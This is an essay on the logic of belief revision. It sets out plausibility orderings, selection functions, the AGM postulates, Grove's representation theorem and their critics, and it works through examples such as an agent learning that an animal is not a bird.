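An ordering can reflect an agent's reasons for her beliefs. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of Abe and Bob, who both believe that the Liberal Party will support a steel subsidy and that Ms. Smith, a Liberal MP, will vote for it. Abe has two independent basic beliefs, one about the party and one about Smith. Bob's basic beliefs are that the party will support the subsidy and that Smith will vote for it if and only if the party supports it. When both learn that the party will not support the subsidy, Abe still believes that Smith will vote for it, but Bob now believes that she won't.

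Both men consider only one of the four worlds possible, the one where the party supports the subsidy and Smith votes for it. Their accessibility relations are therefore identical, with one arrow from each world to that one.

But their plausibility orderings differ. We can construct them by counting, for each world, how many of the man's basic beliefs are false there.

| Basic beliefs that are false | Abe's ordering | Bob's ordering |
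|---|---|---|
| None | party supports, Smith votes for | party supports, Smith votes for |
| One | party supports, Smith votes against; party opposes, Smith votes for | party supports, Smith votes against; party opposes, Smith votes against |
| Two | party opposes, Smith votes against | party opposes, Smith votes for |

After the news, only the two worlds where the party opposes the subsidy remain. Abe considers the world where Smith votes for the subsidy more plausible, while Bob favors the one where she votes against it.

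The Encyclopedia uses the example to support belief bases, which are sets of basic beliefs that need not contain all their logical consequences. Abe and Bob have different belief bases but the same belief set. The Encyclopedia adds that a defender of belief sets can put the difference in the mechanism that selects which beliefs each man keeps. A plausibility ordering is such a mechanism.

### When no world is most plausible

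The rule needs a most plausible world among those where the evidence is true. With finitely many worlds there always is one, but with infinitely many there may not be.

Suppose the agent believes that the animal weighs exactly one kilogram, and finds other weights less plausible the further they are from that. Then someone who has weighed the animal tells her only that it weighs more than a kilogram. A weight of 1.1 kilograms is less plausible than 1.01, which is less plausible than 1.001, and so on without end. Because there is no most plausible weight above one kilogram, the rule leaves her with no accessible worlds and she believes everything, which is the collapse the ordering was meant to prevent.

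This is why van Benthem and Smets require every non-empty set of worlds in a cell to have a most plausible member. Requiring this only of the cell as a whole would not be enough, because the cell in the example already has a most plausible member. We could meet the requirement by counting weights only in whole grams. She would then come to believe that the animal weighs 1,001 grams.

Alternatively, as van Benthem notes, we can change the definition of belief. Under the usual new definition, she believes q conditional on p if there is some p-world such that q is true there and at every p-world at least as plausible. She then believes that the animal weighs more than one kilogram but less than 1.1, less than 1.01, and so on for every weight above one kilogram. Any finite number of these beliefs are consistent, but no world makes all of them true. So she doesn't believe any contradiction, but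 no set of accessible worlds can represent what she believes.

### Selection functions

New worlds can also come from a selection function instead of a plausibility ordering. *A Kripke-Lewis semantics for belief update and belief revision* (Bonanno 2024) keeps the accessibility relation and adds such a function, a device from David Lewis's work on conditionals. For each world w and each sentence p that is true somewhere, the function selects the p-worlds most similar to w. It must select at least one, and if p is true at w, w must be among them. The agent's new accessible worlds are all the p-worlds that the function selects for any currently accessible world.

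In the animal example, the non-bird world most similar to w1, the red bird, is presumably w3, and the one most similar to w2 is w4. If so, the selection function leaves her with both w3 and w4, and she still has no view on the colour. The ordering left her with only w4 because it ranks worlds for her state as a whole, while the selection function starts separately from each world she considers possible.

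This makes selection functions more flexible, as Bonanno shows with a case of two rooms. Each room has a light that comes on when something moves and stays on until someone switches it off by hand. An agent outside believes that the lights are either both on or both off. In one version, nobody has entered, and a camera shows her that the light in room B is on. She should conclude that the light in room A is on too. In the other version, she sees a robot enter room B, which turns the light on if it was off. She should then believe that either both lights are on or only B's is.

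Both versions start with the same accessible worlds and use the same sentence, "the light in B is on". They differ in what the function selects when applied to the world where both lights are off. In the camera case it selects the world where both are on, and in the robot case it selects the world where only B's light is on. The robot case is a world-change update because the news is about a change in the room, and the camera case is a revision.

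For revision, Bonanno requires the function to select only from the accessible worlds where p is true, if there are any, whichever accessible world it starts from. The robot case violates this requirement, which guarantees that revision reduces to refinement when the evidence is compatible with the agent's beliefs. Starting from an accessible world where p is true, the function selects at least that world, and it can select nothing outside this group, so the new accessible worlds are exactly the old ones where p is true. With one more requirement, on combined evidence, these models yield the same revisions as the AGM postulates.

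Bonanno also raises a problem for any theory that derives revised beliefs from conditional ones. In the example, a colleague named Louis never comes to parties, and the narrator believes he is afraid of company. When the narrator supposes that Louis went to yesterday's party, the narrator thinks that he was anxious and left early. But if a reliable source reported that Louis was there, the narrator would need an explanation, and might decide that Louis is not afraid of company after all. Learning something may require giving up the beliefs that made it unlikely, while supposing it does not. Bonanno cites experimental evidence that people treat the two differently, and concludes that the AGM postulates can be read as a theory of supposition.

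A defender of plausibility orderings can accept the distinction and say that the ordering represents how the narrator would respond to learning. The narrator would then rank the worlds where Louis went because he has overcome his fear above those where he went in spite of it. A selection function for supposing could rank them the other way round. But then we can't find out her ordering simply by asking her what she thinks would be true if p were.

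### Leaving the mechanism open

The main device of the logician Krister Segerberg's dynamic doxastic logic, as van Benthem and Smets describe it, is an operator, [\*p], which means "after revision with p". So [\*p] B(q) means that the agent believes q after revising with p. In the models, \*p is a relation that leads from the current state to one or more new states. If it leads to several, the outcome of the revision is not determined. The logic does not specify where the new worlds come from.

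In the animal example, this leaves all three reactions to the expert open, and even allows more than one of them for the same agent. Van Benthem points out that the approach assumes only that the relation changes somehow, and then uses postulates to restrict the changes. It is therefore well suited to comparing theories of revision. But unlike a plausibility ordering, it does not determine what the agent will believe until we add either a particular mechanism or postulates strong enough to settle the matter.

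### Is the ordering put in by hand?

Someone might object that plausibility orderings explain nothing, because each of the three reactions to "not a bird" follows from some ranking of w3 and w4, and we can choose the ranking after seeing what the agent does.

This is true of that one case, but the same ordering also has to determine her reactions to all other evidence. Suppose she believes that the animal is a red bird, so only w1 is accessible, and we require only that she accepts the evidence, stays consistent, and refines her beliefs when the evidence is compatible with them. If evidence rules out w1 and leaves two of the other three worlds, she can keep either or both, which gives three options for each of the three pairs. If it leaves all three, she has seven options. That makes 3 × 3 × 3 × 7 = 189 possible patterns of reaction, and only 13 of them come from an ordering. For example,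 no ordering lets her choose w2 over w3, w3 over w4, and w4 over w2. Her reactions to several pieces of evidence can therefore show that she has no plausibility ordering.

We can also sometimes derive the ordering from something else, as we did with Abe's and Bob's basic beliefs. Probabilities are another possible source, but not under the usual definition of conditional probability. By that definition, the probability that the animal is red given that it is not a bird is the probability that it is a red non-bird divided by the probability that it is not a bird, which is zero if she is certain that it is a bird. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes models that connect belief revision with an extension of probability theory due to Popper, Rényi and de Finetti, in which conditional probabilities are basic and can exist even when the condition has probability zero. We can then rank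 one world at least as high as another if it has a positive probability given that one of the two is actual. With finitely many worlds, her new accessible worlds are those with a positive probability given the evidence.

The revision rule takes the conditional probabilities, or the basic beliefs, as given. She may rank w4 above w3 because she has seen many brown mammals and few red ones, or because of a story she heard as a child. The rule works the same way in both cases, whether or not her reason for the ranking is good.

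## The AGM postulates as conditions on accessible worlds

The AGM postulates are eight conditions on how an agent's beliefs after receiving evidence should relate to her beliefs before it. Unlike the plausibility rule, which uses an ordering of the worlds to determine how she responds to evidence, the postulates don't mention an ordering. We can therefore judge each one without deciding whether people really rank possible worlds. But accepting all eight commits us to such an ordering.

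### The eight conditions

Several of the postulates compare revision with a simpler operation called expansion. To expand her belief set K by a sentence p, the agent adds p and whatever follows from K and p together, and removes nothing. The result is K + p. If K contains the sentences true at every world in R(w), then K + p contains the sentences true at every p-world in R(w), so expansion has the same effect as arrow deletion. In the animal example, where she believes only that the animal is a bird, expansion by "red" leaves w1 accessible. Expansion by "not a bird" leaves no accessible worlds, so K + p contains every sentence.

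We write R(w, p) for the worlds accessible from w after the agent revises by p, so K\*p contains the sentences true at all of them. In this section p is always a plain fact, because evidence about the agent's own beliefs raises separate problems.

| Postulate | Condition on belief sets | Condition on accessible worlds |
|---|---|---|
| Closure | K\*p contains whatever follows from it | any set R(w, p) will do |
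| Success | K\*p contains p | R(w, p) contains only p-worlds |
| Inclusion | K\*p is a subset of K + p | R(w, p) contains every p-world in R(w) |
| Vacuity | if K does not contain "not p", K + p is a subset of K\*p | if R(w) contains a p-world, R(w, p) contains only p-worlds from R(w) |
| Consistency | if p is consistent, so is K\*p | if p is true at some world, R(w, p) is not empty |
| Extensionality | if p and q are logically equivalent, K\*p = K\*q | R(w, p) depends only on which worlds make p true |
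| Superexpansion | K\*(p and q) is a subset of (K\*p) + q | R(w, p and q) contains every q-world in R(w, p) |
| Subexpansion | if K\*p does not contain "not q", (K\*p) + q is a subset of K\*(p and q) | if R(w, p) contains a q-world, R(w, p and q) contains only q-worlds from R(w, p) |

More beliefs mean fewer accessible worlds, so each comparison reverses direction between the two columns. Under Inclusion, for example, the agent gains no beliefs that do not follow from K and p, so every p-world she already considered possible remains accessible. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy states Vacuity as the equation K\*p = K + p, but the table gives only the half that Inclusion does not supply.

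Closure and Extensionality hold automatically when a set of worlds represents an agent's beliefs. Closure holds because the sentences true throughout a set of worlds always include their own consequences. Extensionality holds because logically equivalent sentences, such as "neither a bird nor red" and "not a bird and not red", are true in the same worlds, so a rule that works on sets of worlds must treat them alike.

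Consistency requires that the agent still have an accessible world after receiving any evidence p that is true at some world. The models of the previous section can violate this. The agent's knowledge there left open only the worlds in a cell, so evidence that was false throughout the cell left her with no accessible worlds. To satisfy Consistency in those models, we have to either put every world in the cell, so that she knows nothing for certain except logical truths, or apply the postulate only to evidence that her knowledge leaves open.

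### When revision is just refinement

Suppose that the evidence p is compatible with her beliefs, so R(w) contains at least one p-world. By Inclusion, R(w, p) contains every p-world in R(w). By Vacuity, it contains nothing else. So

R(w, p) = the members of R(w) where p is true,

which is exactly what arrow deletion gives. If she already believes p, nothing changes.

If p contradicts her beliefs, Inclusion and Vacuity no longer constrain her, because K + p contains every sentence. Any K\*p is then a subset of K + p, and the condition in Vacuity is false. When the expert reports that the animal is not a bird, the first six postulates require only that R(w, p) contain at least one world and that all its worlds be non-bird worlds. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy condenses the six postulates into a similar rule, in which the new set contains only p-worlds, is not empty if there are any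 p-worlds, and consists of the p-worlds in the old set if there are any of those.

Superexpansion and Subexpansion together require that if she would still consider q possible after learning p, then learning "p and q" at once gives the same result as learning p and then refining by q. Inclusion and Vacuity are the special case where p is a tautology, since learning a tautology changes nothing.

For example, suppose an agent believes that the animal is a red bird, so that only w1 is accessible. A source tells her that it is not a red bird, and w2, where it is a bird but not red, becomes the only accessible world. Suppose the source had instead told her that the animal is not a red bird but is either a bird or red. This also excludes w4, leaving w2 and w3. Superexpansion requires her to keep w2, and Subexpansion forbids her to add w3. The extra information excludes only a world she would not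 have accepted anyway, so it gives her no reason to change her mind about the others. Similarly, a diner who picks the fish from a menu of fish, beef and pasta should not switch to beef on hearing that the pasta has run out.

A single condition due to Hans Rott can replace both postulates once the other six hold. It requires K\*(p or q) to equal K\*p, K\*q, or the set of beliefs they share. If she learns that the animal is either a brown bird or a red mammal, she must either react as if she had learned one of these or stay undecided between them.

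We counted 189 ways in which this agent could react to evidence if she only had to accept it, stay consistent and refine when she can. These are exactly the revision operations that satisfy the first six postulates for her. Superexpansion and Subexpansion rule out 176 of them, including the cycle in which she prefers w2 to w3, w3 to w4, and w4 to w2. Suppose that she has these preferences and learns only that the animal is not a red bird. By Consistency, at least one of the three worlds must be accessible. If w2 is, Superexpansion requires it to remain accessible when she chooses between w2 and w4, but in that case only w4 is accessible. The same problem arises for w3 and w4.

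### The representation theorem

The 13 operations that remain are the ones that come from a plausibility ordering, and this is no accident. In 1988 Adam Grove proved that a revision operation satisfies all eight postulates if and only if there is a total ordering of the worlds, with ties allowed, such that

- the top level of the ordering is R(w), and
- for every p, R(w, p) contains the most plausible p-worlds.

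Grove stated the result using spheres, which are nested sets of worlds with R(w) at the centre. Huber (2013), in *Belief Revision I*, compares this arrangement to an onion. After the agent learns p, the accessible worlds are the p-worlds in the smallest sphere that contains any. Each sphere consists of all the worlds down to some level of the ordering, so the two versions are equivalent. The computer scientists Hirofumi Katsuno and Alberto Mendelzon gave the version with orderings in 1991, for languages with finitely many basic sentences.

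One direction is easy to prove, namely that revision satisfies the AGM postulates if it picks the most plausible p-worlds of an ordering. If some of these p-worlds are q-worlds, then those q-worlds are exactly the most plausible worlds where both p and q are true, which gives Superexpansion and Subexpansion. The other postulates follow directly from the rule.

For the other direction, we have to construct the ordering from her reactions. Assume that there are finitely many worlds and that for every set of worlds X some sentence is true at exactly the worlds in X. By Extensionality, it doesn't matter which such sentence we use, so we can write pick(X) for the worlds accessible after she learns it. Success and Consistency ensure that pick(X) is a non-empty subset of X. In this notation, Superexpansion and Subexpansion together become one fact:

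if Y is a subset of X and pick(X) contains a member of Y, then pick(Y) = the members of pick(X) that are in Y.

We rank v at least as high as u if v is in pick({v, u}), that is, if v would be accessible after she learned that one of these two worlds is actual. We still have to check four things.

1. *Any two worlds are comparable.* Since pick({v, u}) is not empty, it contains v or u.
2. *The ranking is transitive.* Suppose that v ranks at least as high as u, and u at least as high as t. Consider pick({v, u, t}), which must contain at least one of the three. If it contains t, the fact above, applied to the pair u and t, shows that it also contains u. If it contains u, the same argument for v and u shows that it contains v. So it contains v in every case. Applying the fact to v and t, we find that pick({v, t}) contains v.
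3. *She accepts the highest-ranked worlds.* If v is in pick(X) and u is any other member of X, then v is in pick({v, u}), so v ranks at least as high as u. Conversely, suppose that v ranks at least as high as everything in X. Take any u in pick(X). Since v is in pick({v, u}), the fact puts v in pick(X) as well.
4. *The top level is R(w).* Let X contain all the worlds. Learning that the actual world is one of them is learning a tautology, so by Inclusion and Vacuity, pick(X) is R(w).

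We can use the theorem to count the revision operations in the animal example. There are 15 non-empty sets of worlds, so there are 15 consistent pieces of evidence up to logical equivalence. With w1 and w2 on top, 12 of these are compatible with her beliefs, and refinement determines the result for each. "A red non-bird" and "a non-bird that is not red" each leave one world. The remaining piece of evidence is "not a bird", after which her accessible worlds can be w3, w4 or both. So three revision operations satisfy the postulates, one for each way of ranking w3 and w4. Superexpansion and Subexpansion add no constraint in this example, because she has a choice for only one piece of evidence.

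The postulates therefore do not determine what she should believe about the colour after the expert speaks. Delgrande, Peppas and Woltran describe the framework in *General Belief Revision* as a set of constraints, which offers no further advice on how to construct a particular operation. The theorem also does not prove that picking the most plausible worlds makes the smallest change to her beliefs, and it concerns a single belief set. An ordering determines K\*p, but the postulates do not supply the new ordering she would need for the next piece of evidence.

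With infinitely many worlds, we need one more condition, that for every consistent sentence, at least one of the worlds where it is true is most plausible among them. This condition fails in the example of the animal that probably weighs one kilogram. Grove requires it only for sets of worlds that some sentence describes.

The construction also requires the language to have, for every pair of worlds, a sentence true at exactly those two. Some databases use Horn logic, which is faster to compute with but cannot express "it is a bird or it is red". It has no sentence true at exactly w2 and w3, so we cannot ask what she would believe on learning that one of those two is actual. Delgrande and colleagues show that a version of the theorem holds in such languages if we add a postulate against cycles and a further constraint on the orderings. Both additions are redundant in classical logic.

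### Evidence she should not accept

Success, the postulate that critics most often reject, requires the agent to accept whatever she is told, however implausible. Booth and Varzinczak (2026), in *Interval Orders, Biorders and Credibility-limited Belief Revision*, give the example, adapted from Eduardo Fermé, of someone who hears "My five-year-old nephew had lunch with King Charles today". It would be reasonable not to believe this.

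Sven Ove Hansson and colleagues developed credibility-limited revision, in which the agent has a set of credible sentences. She revises by p as usual if p is in the set, and otherwise keeps her beliefs as they are. Steiner's approach is an extreme case in which only sentences compatible with the agent's beliefs are credible, so she keeps all her arrows when she hears something she believes to be false.

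In Makinson's screened revision, a statement is credible if it is consistent with the core beliefs that the agent will not give up. Suppose the agent in the animal example has one core belief, "if it is red, it is a bird", which excludes w3. If the expert says that the animal is red and not a bird, the agent rejects the whole statement. But if the expert says only that it is not a bird, the agent accepts this and moves to w4. A variant called selective revision lets her accept part of a statement. If she is told that the animal is a red mammal, she could accept "red" and ignore the rest.

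Her core beliefs determine the set of worlds she is prepared to consider, and a sentence is credible if it is true at one of them. So whenever she finds a sentence credible, she also finds its consequences credible. Booth and Varzinczak think this is too strong. She would reject the claim that the nephew had lunch with the king if she heard it on its own, but she would find it credible if someone added that King Charles visited a local school today. The longer story entails the claim she would reject, so no fixed set of worlds can represent her attitude.

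They require instead that if two sentences are credible, so is "one or the other". The lunch claim is equivalent to "lunch with a school visit, or lunch without one". Since she finds the first alternative credible and the lunch claim incredible, she must find a lunch without a visit incredible. They represent such an agent with an ordering that marks some levels as impossible. She rejects a sentence if the most plausible worlds where it is true are on an impossible level. This gives the right results, but it makes the ordering harder to interpret, because worlds with a lunch and no visit, which she refuses to accept, rank as more plausible than worlds with both, which she would accept.

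A defender of Success can point out that these models still contain an ordinary revision operation. The agent first decides whether to accept the evidence, then revises by what she has accepted, and Success holds in the second step. On this view, K\*p represents her beliefs once she has accepted p, not once she has heard it. I think this is right, but it leaves most of the problem in deciding whether to accept the evidence, and the AGM postulates give no guidance on that.

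### Beliefs that are only probable

Vacuity faces a different difficulty if believing something only means finding it probable enough. Richard Foley's Lockean thesis is that it is rational to believe a sentence when its probability reaches a certain threshold.

Let the threshold be 0.75. The counterexample has a hypothesis H, such as "it is a bird", and a piece of evidence E, such as "it is red". The probability of H and E together is 0.3, of H without E is 0.5, and of E without H is 0.2.

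| World | Probability before | Probability after she sees that it is red |
|---|---|---|
| w1 (red bird) | 0.3 | 0.6 |
| w2 (bird, not red) | 0.5 | 0 |
| w3 (red, not a bird) | 0.2 | 0.4 |
| w4 (neither) | 0 | 0 |

At the start, "bird" has probability 0.8, so she believes it. "Red" and "not red" each have probability 0.5, so she has no view on the colour. Any sentence false at w1 or w2 has probability at most 0.7, so she believes exactly the sentences that are true at both. Her accessible worlds are w1 and w2, as in the original example.

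Then she sees that the animal is red. Since she did not believe "not red", Vacuity requires her to keep believing that it is a bird, which would leave only w1 accessible. But the probability of "bird" is now 0.3 divided by 0.5, which is 0.6, so she no longer believes it, and w3, which was inaccessible before, is now accessible along with w1. The evidence was compatible with everything she believed, but it counted against "bird" because redness was much less likely for a bird (0.375) than for a non-bird (1).

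Lockean beliefs can also violate Closure. If four worlds each have probability 0.25 and the threshold is still 0.75, she believes of each world that it is not the actual one, and no world makes all four beliefs true. In *On Lockean beliefs that are deductively closed and minimal change*, Flaminio, Godo and colleagues (2025) work out when Closure holds. If every world has a positive probability, her beliefs are closed under logical consequence exactly when some sentence passes the threshold, represents everything she believes, and is true only at worlds that are each more probable than all the worlds where it is false put together. To satisfy Closure, an agent with n accessible worlds must therefore give that sentence a probability above n/(n + 1), which is two thirds for two worlds and about 0.91 for ten.

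They also propose a gentler way of revising, in which the agent raises the probability of the evidence only to the threshold instead of to 1. She keeps the relative probabilities among the worlds where the evidence is true, and among those where it is false. If she already believes the evidence, she changes nothing. Success, Inclusion and Extensionality hold for this method, but Closure, Consistency and Vacuity can fail. In our example, the probability of "red" would rise from 0.5 to 0.75. That gives w1 a probability of 0.45, w2 0.25 and w3 0.3, so "bird" falls to 0.7 and she still loses the belief. In Flaminio and colleagues' counterexample, the threshold is 7/8 and a belief falls from 7/8 to 17/24.

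Hannes Leitgeb's reply keeps the link between belief and probability. On his account, high probability is necessary for belief but not sufficient. The sentence that sums up her beliefs must also be stable, that is, its probability must stay above the threshold if she learns anything compatible with it. For a threshold of 0.75, this requires every world where the sentence is true to be more than three times as probable as all the worlds where it is false combined. "Bird" fails because its two worlds have probabilities 0.3 and 0.5, both less than 3 × 0.2 = 0.6. So she should not have believed that the animal was a bird in the first place, and there is no such belief for Vacuity to require her to keep.

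If we lower the threshold to 0.5, "bird" becomes stable, because w1 and w2 are each more probable than w3. But she can lose her entitlement to this belief by considering a further question, even if she learns nothing. Suppose she also wonders whether the animal is male, and splits w1 into two worlds with probability 0.15 each. Each is less probable than w3. If she learned that the animal is either a male red bird or not a bird, the probability of "bird" would be 0.15 divided by 0.35, or about 0.43. This is below the threshold, so "bird" is no longer stable.

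Alternatively, a defender of Vacuity can say that an agent who gives w3 a probability of 0.2 has not ruled it out, so w3 was accessible all along. If she believes only what has probability 1, evidence with a positive probability can never make her lose a belief. This view is coherent, but it implies that she believes very little of what we would ordinarily say she believes. Whether rationality requires Vacuity depends largely on whether believing something means ruling out the alternatives or only treating them as unlikely.

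### Comparisons that are not exact

A total ordering requires ties to be transitive. If w2 is level with w3, and w3 with w4, then w2 must be level with w4. This requirement is doubtful for judgments with limited precision. Someone may be unable to tell the first of three shades of red from the second, or the second from the third, and still see that the first and third differ.

Booth and Varzinczak give each world an interval of ranks instead of a single rank, where lower numbers mean more plausible. One world is strictly more plausible than another only if its whole interval lies below the other's. After the agent learns p, the accessible worlds are the p-worlds for which no other p-world is strictly more plausible.

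The agent who believes that the animal is a red bird could assign the interval [0, 0] to w1, [1, 1] to w2, [1, 2] to w3, and [2, 2] to w4. She finds a brown bird more plausible than a brown mammal, but her view of a red mammal's plausibility is too vague to rank it against either.

- If she learns that the animal is not a red bird, w2 and w3 become accessible, since w2 beats w4.
- If she learns that it is not a bird, w3 and w4 become accessible, since neither beats the other.

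This violates Subexpansion. After learning "not a red bird", she would still consider a non-bird possible, namely w3. So when she learns that the animal is not a bird, Subexpansion allows only w3 and requires her to believe that the animal is red. But w4 was excluded only because w2 beats it, and the new evidence has eliminated w2, so it seems reasonable for her to have no view on the colour.

Vacuity can fail too. The previous section described an agent who considered w1 and w2 possible but could not compare w1 with w3. Her reactions are the same if we give w2 the interval from 0 to 0, w1 from 0 to 1, w3 from 1 to 1, and w4 from 2 to 2. When she sees that the animal is red, w1 and w3 are both accessible because their intervals overlap. To restore Vacuity, we can require every accessible world to be strictly more plausible than every world that is not accessible. Subexpansion can still fail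 under this requirement, as it did for the agent who believed in the red bird.

Booth and Varzinczak prove a representation theorem for interval orders. The other six postulates still hold, and a condition on "or" sentences replaces Superexpansion. They replace the postulate they give up with a weaker principle: if she would believe r after learning "p or q", then she would believe r after learning p or after learning q.

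I find the case for Subexpansion weaker than the case for Superexpansion, because an agent whose plausibility ranking is vague may be responding correctly to vague evidence. Someone who prefers total orderings might answer that the AGM agent is already idealised, since she believes every consequence of her beliefs, so we may as well assume that she makes exact comparisons too. But there is a correct answer about what follows from her beliefs, because logic fixes it, and nothing similar fixes exactly how plausible a red mammal is.

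### Supposing and learning

Giacomo Bonanno holds that the postulates are not about learning. If he is right, some of these objections may look different. His view builds on a translation of the postulates into the language of belief and conditionals.

*A modal logic translation of the AGM axioms for belief revision* (Bonanno 2025) uses the selection functions described in the previous section. The conditional p > q, read "if p were the case, q would be the case", is true at a world if q is true at all the p-worlds that the function selects for that world. Then q belongs to K\*p exactly when B(p > q) is true, meaning that the agent believes the conditional. In the table, p → q is the weaker "if" that is true whenever p is false, and "possible" means true at some world.

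| Postulate | Principle about belief |
|---|---|
| Closure | if B(p > q) and B(p > (q → r)), then B(p > r) |
| Success | B(p > p) |
| Inclusion | if p is possible and B(p > q), then B(p → q) |
| Vacuity | if not B(not p), and B(p → q), then B(p > q) |
| Consistency | if p is possible and B(p > q), then not B(p > not q) |
| Extensionality | if p and q are logically equivalent, B(p > r) if and only if B(q > r) |
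| Superexpansion | if "p and q" is possible and B((p and q) > r), then B(p > (q → r)) |
| Subexpansion | if not B(p > not q), and B(p > (q → r)), then B((p and q) > (q and r)) |

Closure and Extensionality hold in all of these models. Each of the other six postulates holds under every interpretation of the basic sentences exactly when the accessibility relation and the selection function have a corresponding property. For Success, the property is that for any accessible world and any non-empty set of worlds E, the function selects only members of E. If it selected a world outside E for some accessible world, we could let p be true at exactly the worlds in E, and then B(p > p) would be false.

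Under this translation, Inclusion and Vacuity together imply that if p is compatible with her beliefs, she believes p > q exactly when she believes p → q. This is plausible as a principle about what she would conclude on supposing p, because she can keep all her other beliefs while she supposes it. Bonanno (2026) argues in *Supposing and learning* that it is wrong as a principle about what she should believe on learning p.

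In his example, the narrator knows that their friend Steve went to a neighbour's shrimp-and-lobster party, and believes, though not strongly, that Steve is allergic to shellfish. The narrator does not know whether Steve ate anything, but believes that if he did, he got sick. Supposing that Steve ate, the narrator concludes that he got sick. But if the narrator learns that Steve did eat, the natural conclusion may be that he has no allergy after all. Vacuity rules this out because the narrator had no belief about whether he ate. The same reasoning applies to Subexpansion if the narrator also doesn't know whether Steve went to the party.

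The example of Louis, who never comes to parties, threatened the postulates less because the news about him contradicted a belief, and an ordering could represent the narrator's response. The same is true of an example from Stalnaker that Bonanno discusses. The narrator believes that Private Jones is a coward and that the general, a good judge of character, sends only brave men into battle. The narrator thinks Jones would run away if he were sent into battle. But on learning that Jones was sent, the narrator concludes that he is brave. An ordering that ranks worlds by how well they fit the general's good judgment would give this result. No ordering with the narrator's beliefs on top gives the right result for Steve, because the postulates do not let the narrator look beyond the accessible worlds.

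Bonanno's alternative for learning keeps Closure, Success, Consistency and Extensionality, and replaces the other four with weaker conditions. As conditions on accessible worlds, they are:

- if she already believes the evidence, her accessible worlds do not change;
- if the evidence is compatible with her beliefs, at least one of the accessible worlds where it is true remains accessible;
- any world accessible after she learns "p or q" would be accessible after she learned p or after she learned q.

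The second condition conflicts with Bonanno's suggestion that the narrator in the example might go as far as believing that Steve did not get sick. At every accessible world where Steve ate, he got sick, so if one of those worlds has to remain accessible, the narrator can at most suspend judgment. So either the condition is too strong or the narrator may not form that belief.

Reading the postulates as a theory of supposition removes the objection to Success. "If the nephew had lunch with the king, he had lunch with the king" is trivially true, and one can agree with it without finding the story credible. But on this reading the postulates no longer specify what the agent should believe when the expert speaks, which was the purpose of the theory of revision.

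Those who want to keep Vacuity for learning can answer the Steve example as they answered the one about probability. The narrator's belief in the allergy is weak, and someone who would give it up on hearing that Steve ate had not excluded the worlds where he has no allergy. If those worlds were accessible from the start, the narrator did not believe "if he ate, he got sick", and learning that he ate is an ordinary refinement. This answer preserves the postulate in every such case, but it denies that people have many of the beliefs they would say they have.

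## Minimal change: what is kept, and measured how

The AGM postulates do not settle which of the three reactions to the bird expert the agent should have. Many writers on belief revision appeal to a further principle here, that she should change her beliefs as little as possible. The argument for it has two premises:

1. Beliefs are worth keeping. An agent usually has reasons for what she believes, and she needs her beliefs in order to act.
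2. Evidence that contradicts her beliefs forces her to give up some of them, but rarely all.

So she should give up no more than the evidence forces her to.

In *Two Dogmas of Belief Revision*, Rott compares minimal change with the philosopher W. V. Quine's view that changes of belief should disturb the existing system as little as possible. Rott notes that the principle needs limits, since an agent who ignored all evidence would change her beliefs least. We therefore compare only what Rott calls candidate revisions, in which the agent accepts the evidence, stays consistent and believes whatever follows from her beliefs. This restriction does not settle how to measure change, and different measures lead to different beliefs.

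### Counting beliefs

The obvious measure is how many beliefs she loses. In the example she starts with four, up to logical equivalence: "it is a bird", "it is a bird or it is red", "if it is red, it is a bird", and the tautology. She has to give up "it is a bird". She can keep either "it is a bird or it is red" or "if it is red, it is a bird", but not both, because together they imply that it is a bird. If she keeps the first and adds that it is not a bird, she concludes that it is red. If she keeps the second, she concludes that it is not red.

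So an agent who loses as few beliefs as possible forms a view on the colour, although she had none before and the expert did not mention it. This happens in every example, because the more worlds she adds, the fewer sentences are true at all her accessible worlds. To keep the most beliefs, she must add only one world where the evidence is true. Once she has removed the worlds where the evidence is false, only that world is left, so she has a view on everything. If she had also wondered whether the animal was male or could fly, she would now have answers to those questions too.

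A remainder is a largest subset of her beliefs that does not imply a given sentence, and a maxichoice rule always keeps exactly one remainder. Rott notes that Alchourrón, Gärdenfors and Makinson always opposed using maxichoice on logically closed belief sets. At the opposite extreme, full meet keeps only the beliefs that all the remainders share. Here they share only the tautology, so w3 and w4 both become accessible and she still has no view on the colour. That seems sensible in this case, but full meet also makes w3 and w4 accessible if she had believed that the animal was a red bird, so that only w1 was accessible. She then loses her belief that the animal is red.

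AGM's own construction, partial meet, lies between the two. A selection function picks the best remainders, and she keeps the beliefs they all share. But each of the three reactions to the expert comes from some selection function, so what she believes depends on the function rather than on how many beliefs she loses.

Maxichoice gives the agent beliefs that she has no evidence for, so perhaps we should count the beliefs she gains as well as those she loses. Rott proves that we then cannot rank the candidate revisions by inclusion. Suppose that the evidence p contradicts her belief set K, and K' and K'' are two different candidate revisions. One of them, say K'', contains a sentence r that the other lacks.

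- "Not p, or r" is in K, because "not p" is, and in K'', because r is. It is not in K', because K' contains p and would then contain r too. So K' loses this sentence and K'' keeps it.
- "p and r" is in K'', but not in K' or K. So K'' gains this sentence and K' does not.

Each candidate therefore makes a change that the other avoids. Counting the changes doesn't help either. We can see this if we count sentences up to logical equivalence when she learns that the animal is not a bird.

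| Belief before | New accessible worlds | Beliefs lost | Beliefs gained | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "bird" | w3 | 2 | 6 | 8 |
| "bird" | w4 | 2 | 6 | 8 |
| "bird" | w3, w4 | 3 | 3 | 6 |
| "red bird" | w3 | 4 | 4 | 8 |
| "red bird" | w4 | 4 | 4 | 8 |
| "red bird" | w3, w4 | 6 | 2 | 8 |

If an agent starts with only one accessible world, all candidates have the same total, so the count cannot distinguish keeping "red" from forgetting it. If she starts with more than one, the total is always smallest when she accepts every world where the evidence is true, which means keeping the fewest of her old beliefs.

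Schulte (2002), in *Minimal belief change, Pareto-optimality and logical consequence*, compares lost beliefs and gained beliefs separately. It applies the Pareto principle from economics, which rejects a change only if another is smaller in one respect and no larger in the other. Rott's proof implies that this test never rejects a candidate when the evidence contradicts her beliefs. It rejects some when the evidence is compatible with them. Suppose she believes that the animal is a bird and sees that it is red. Moving to w3 alone fails the test, because with both w1 and w3 she would lose the same beliefs and gain fewer. Moving to both w1 and w3 passes, because although she gives up "bird", which the evidence did not contradict, she gains fewer beliefs than she would with w1 alone. The Pareto test therefore permits violations of Vacuity.

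### Counting facts

Dalal (1988), in *Investigations Into a Theory of Knowledge Base Revision*, measures change by comparing worlds instead of belief sets. The distance between two worlds is the number of basic sentences that are true at one and false at the other. To revise by p, we start with the accessible worlds. If p is false at all of them, we add every world that differs from one of them in a single basic sentence, and repeat this until p is true at one of the worlds reached. The p-worlds reached become the new accessible worlds.

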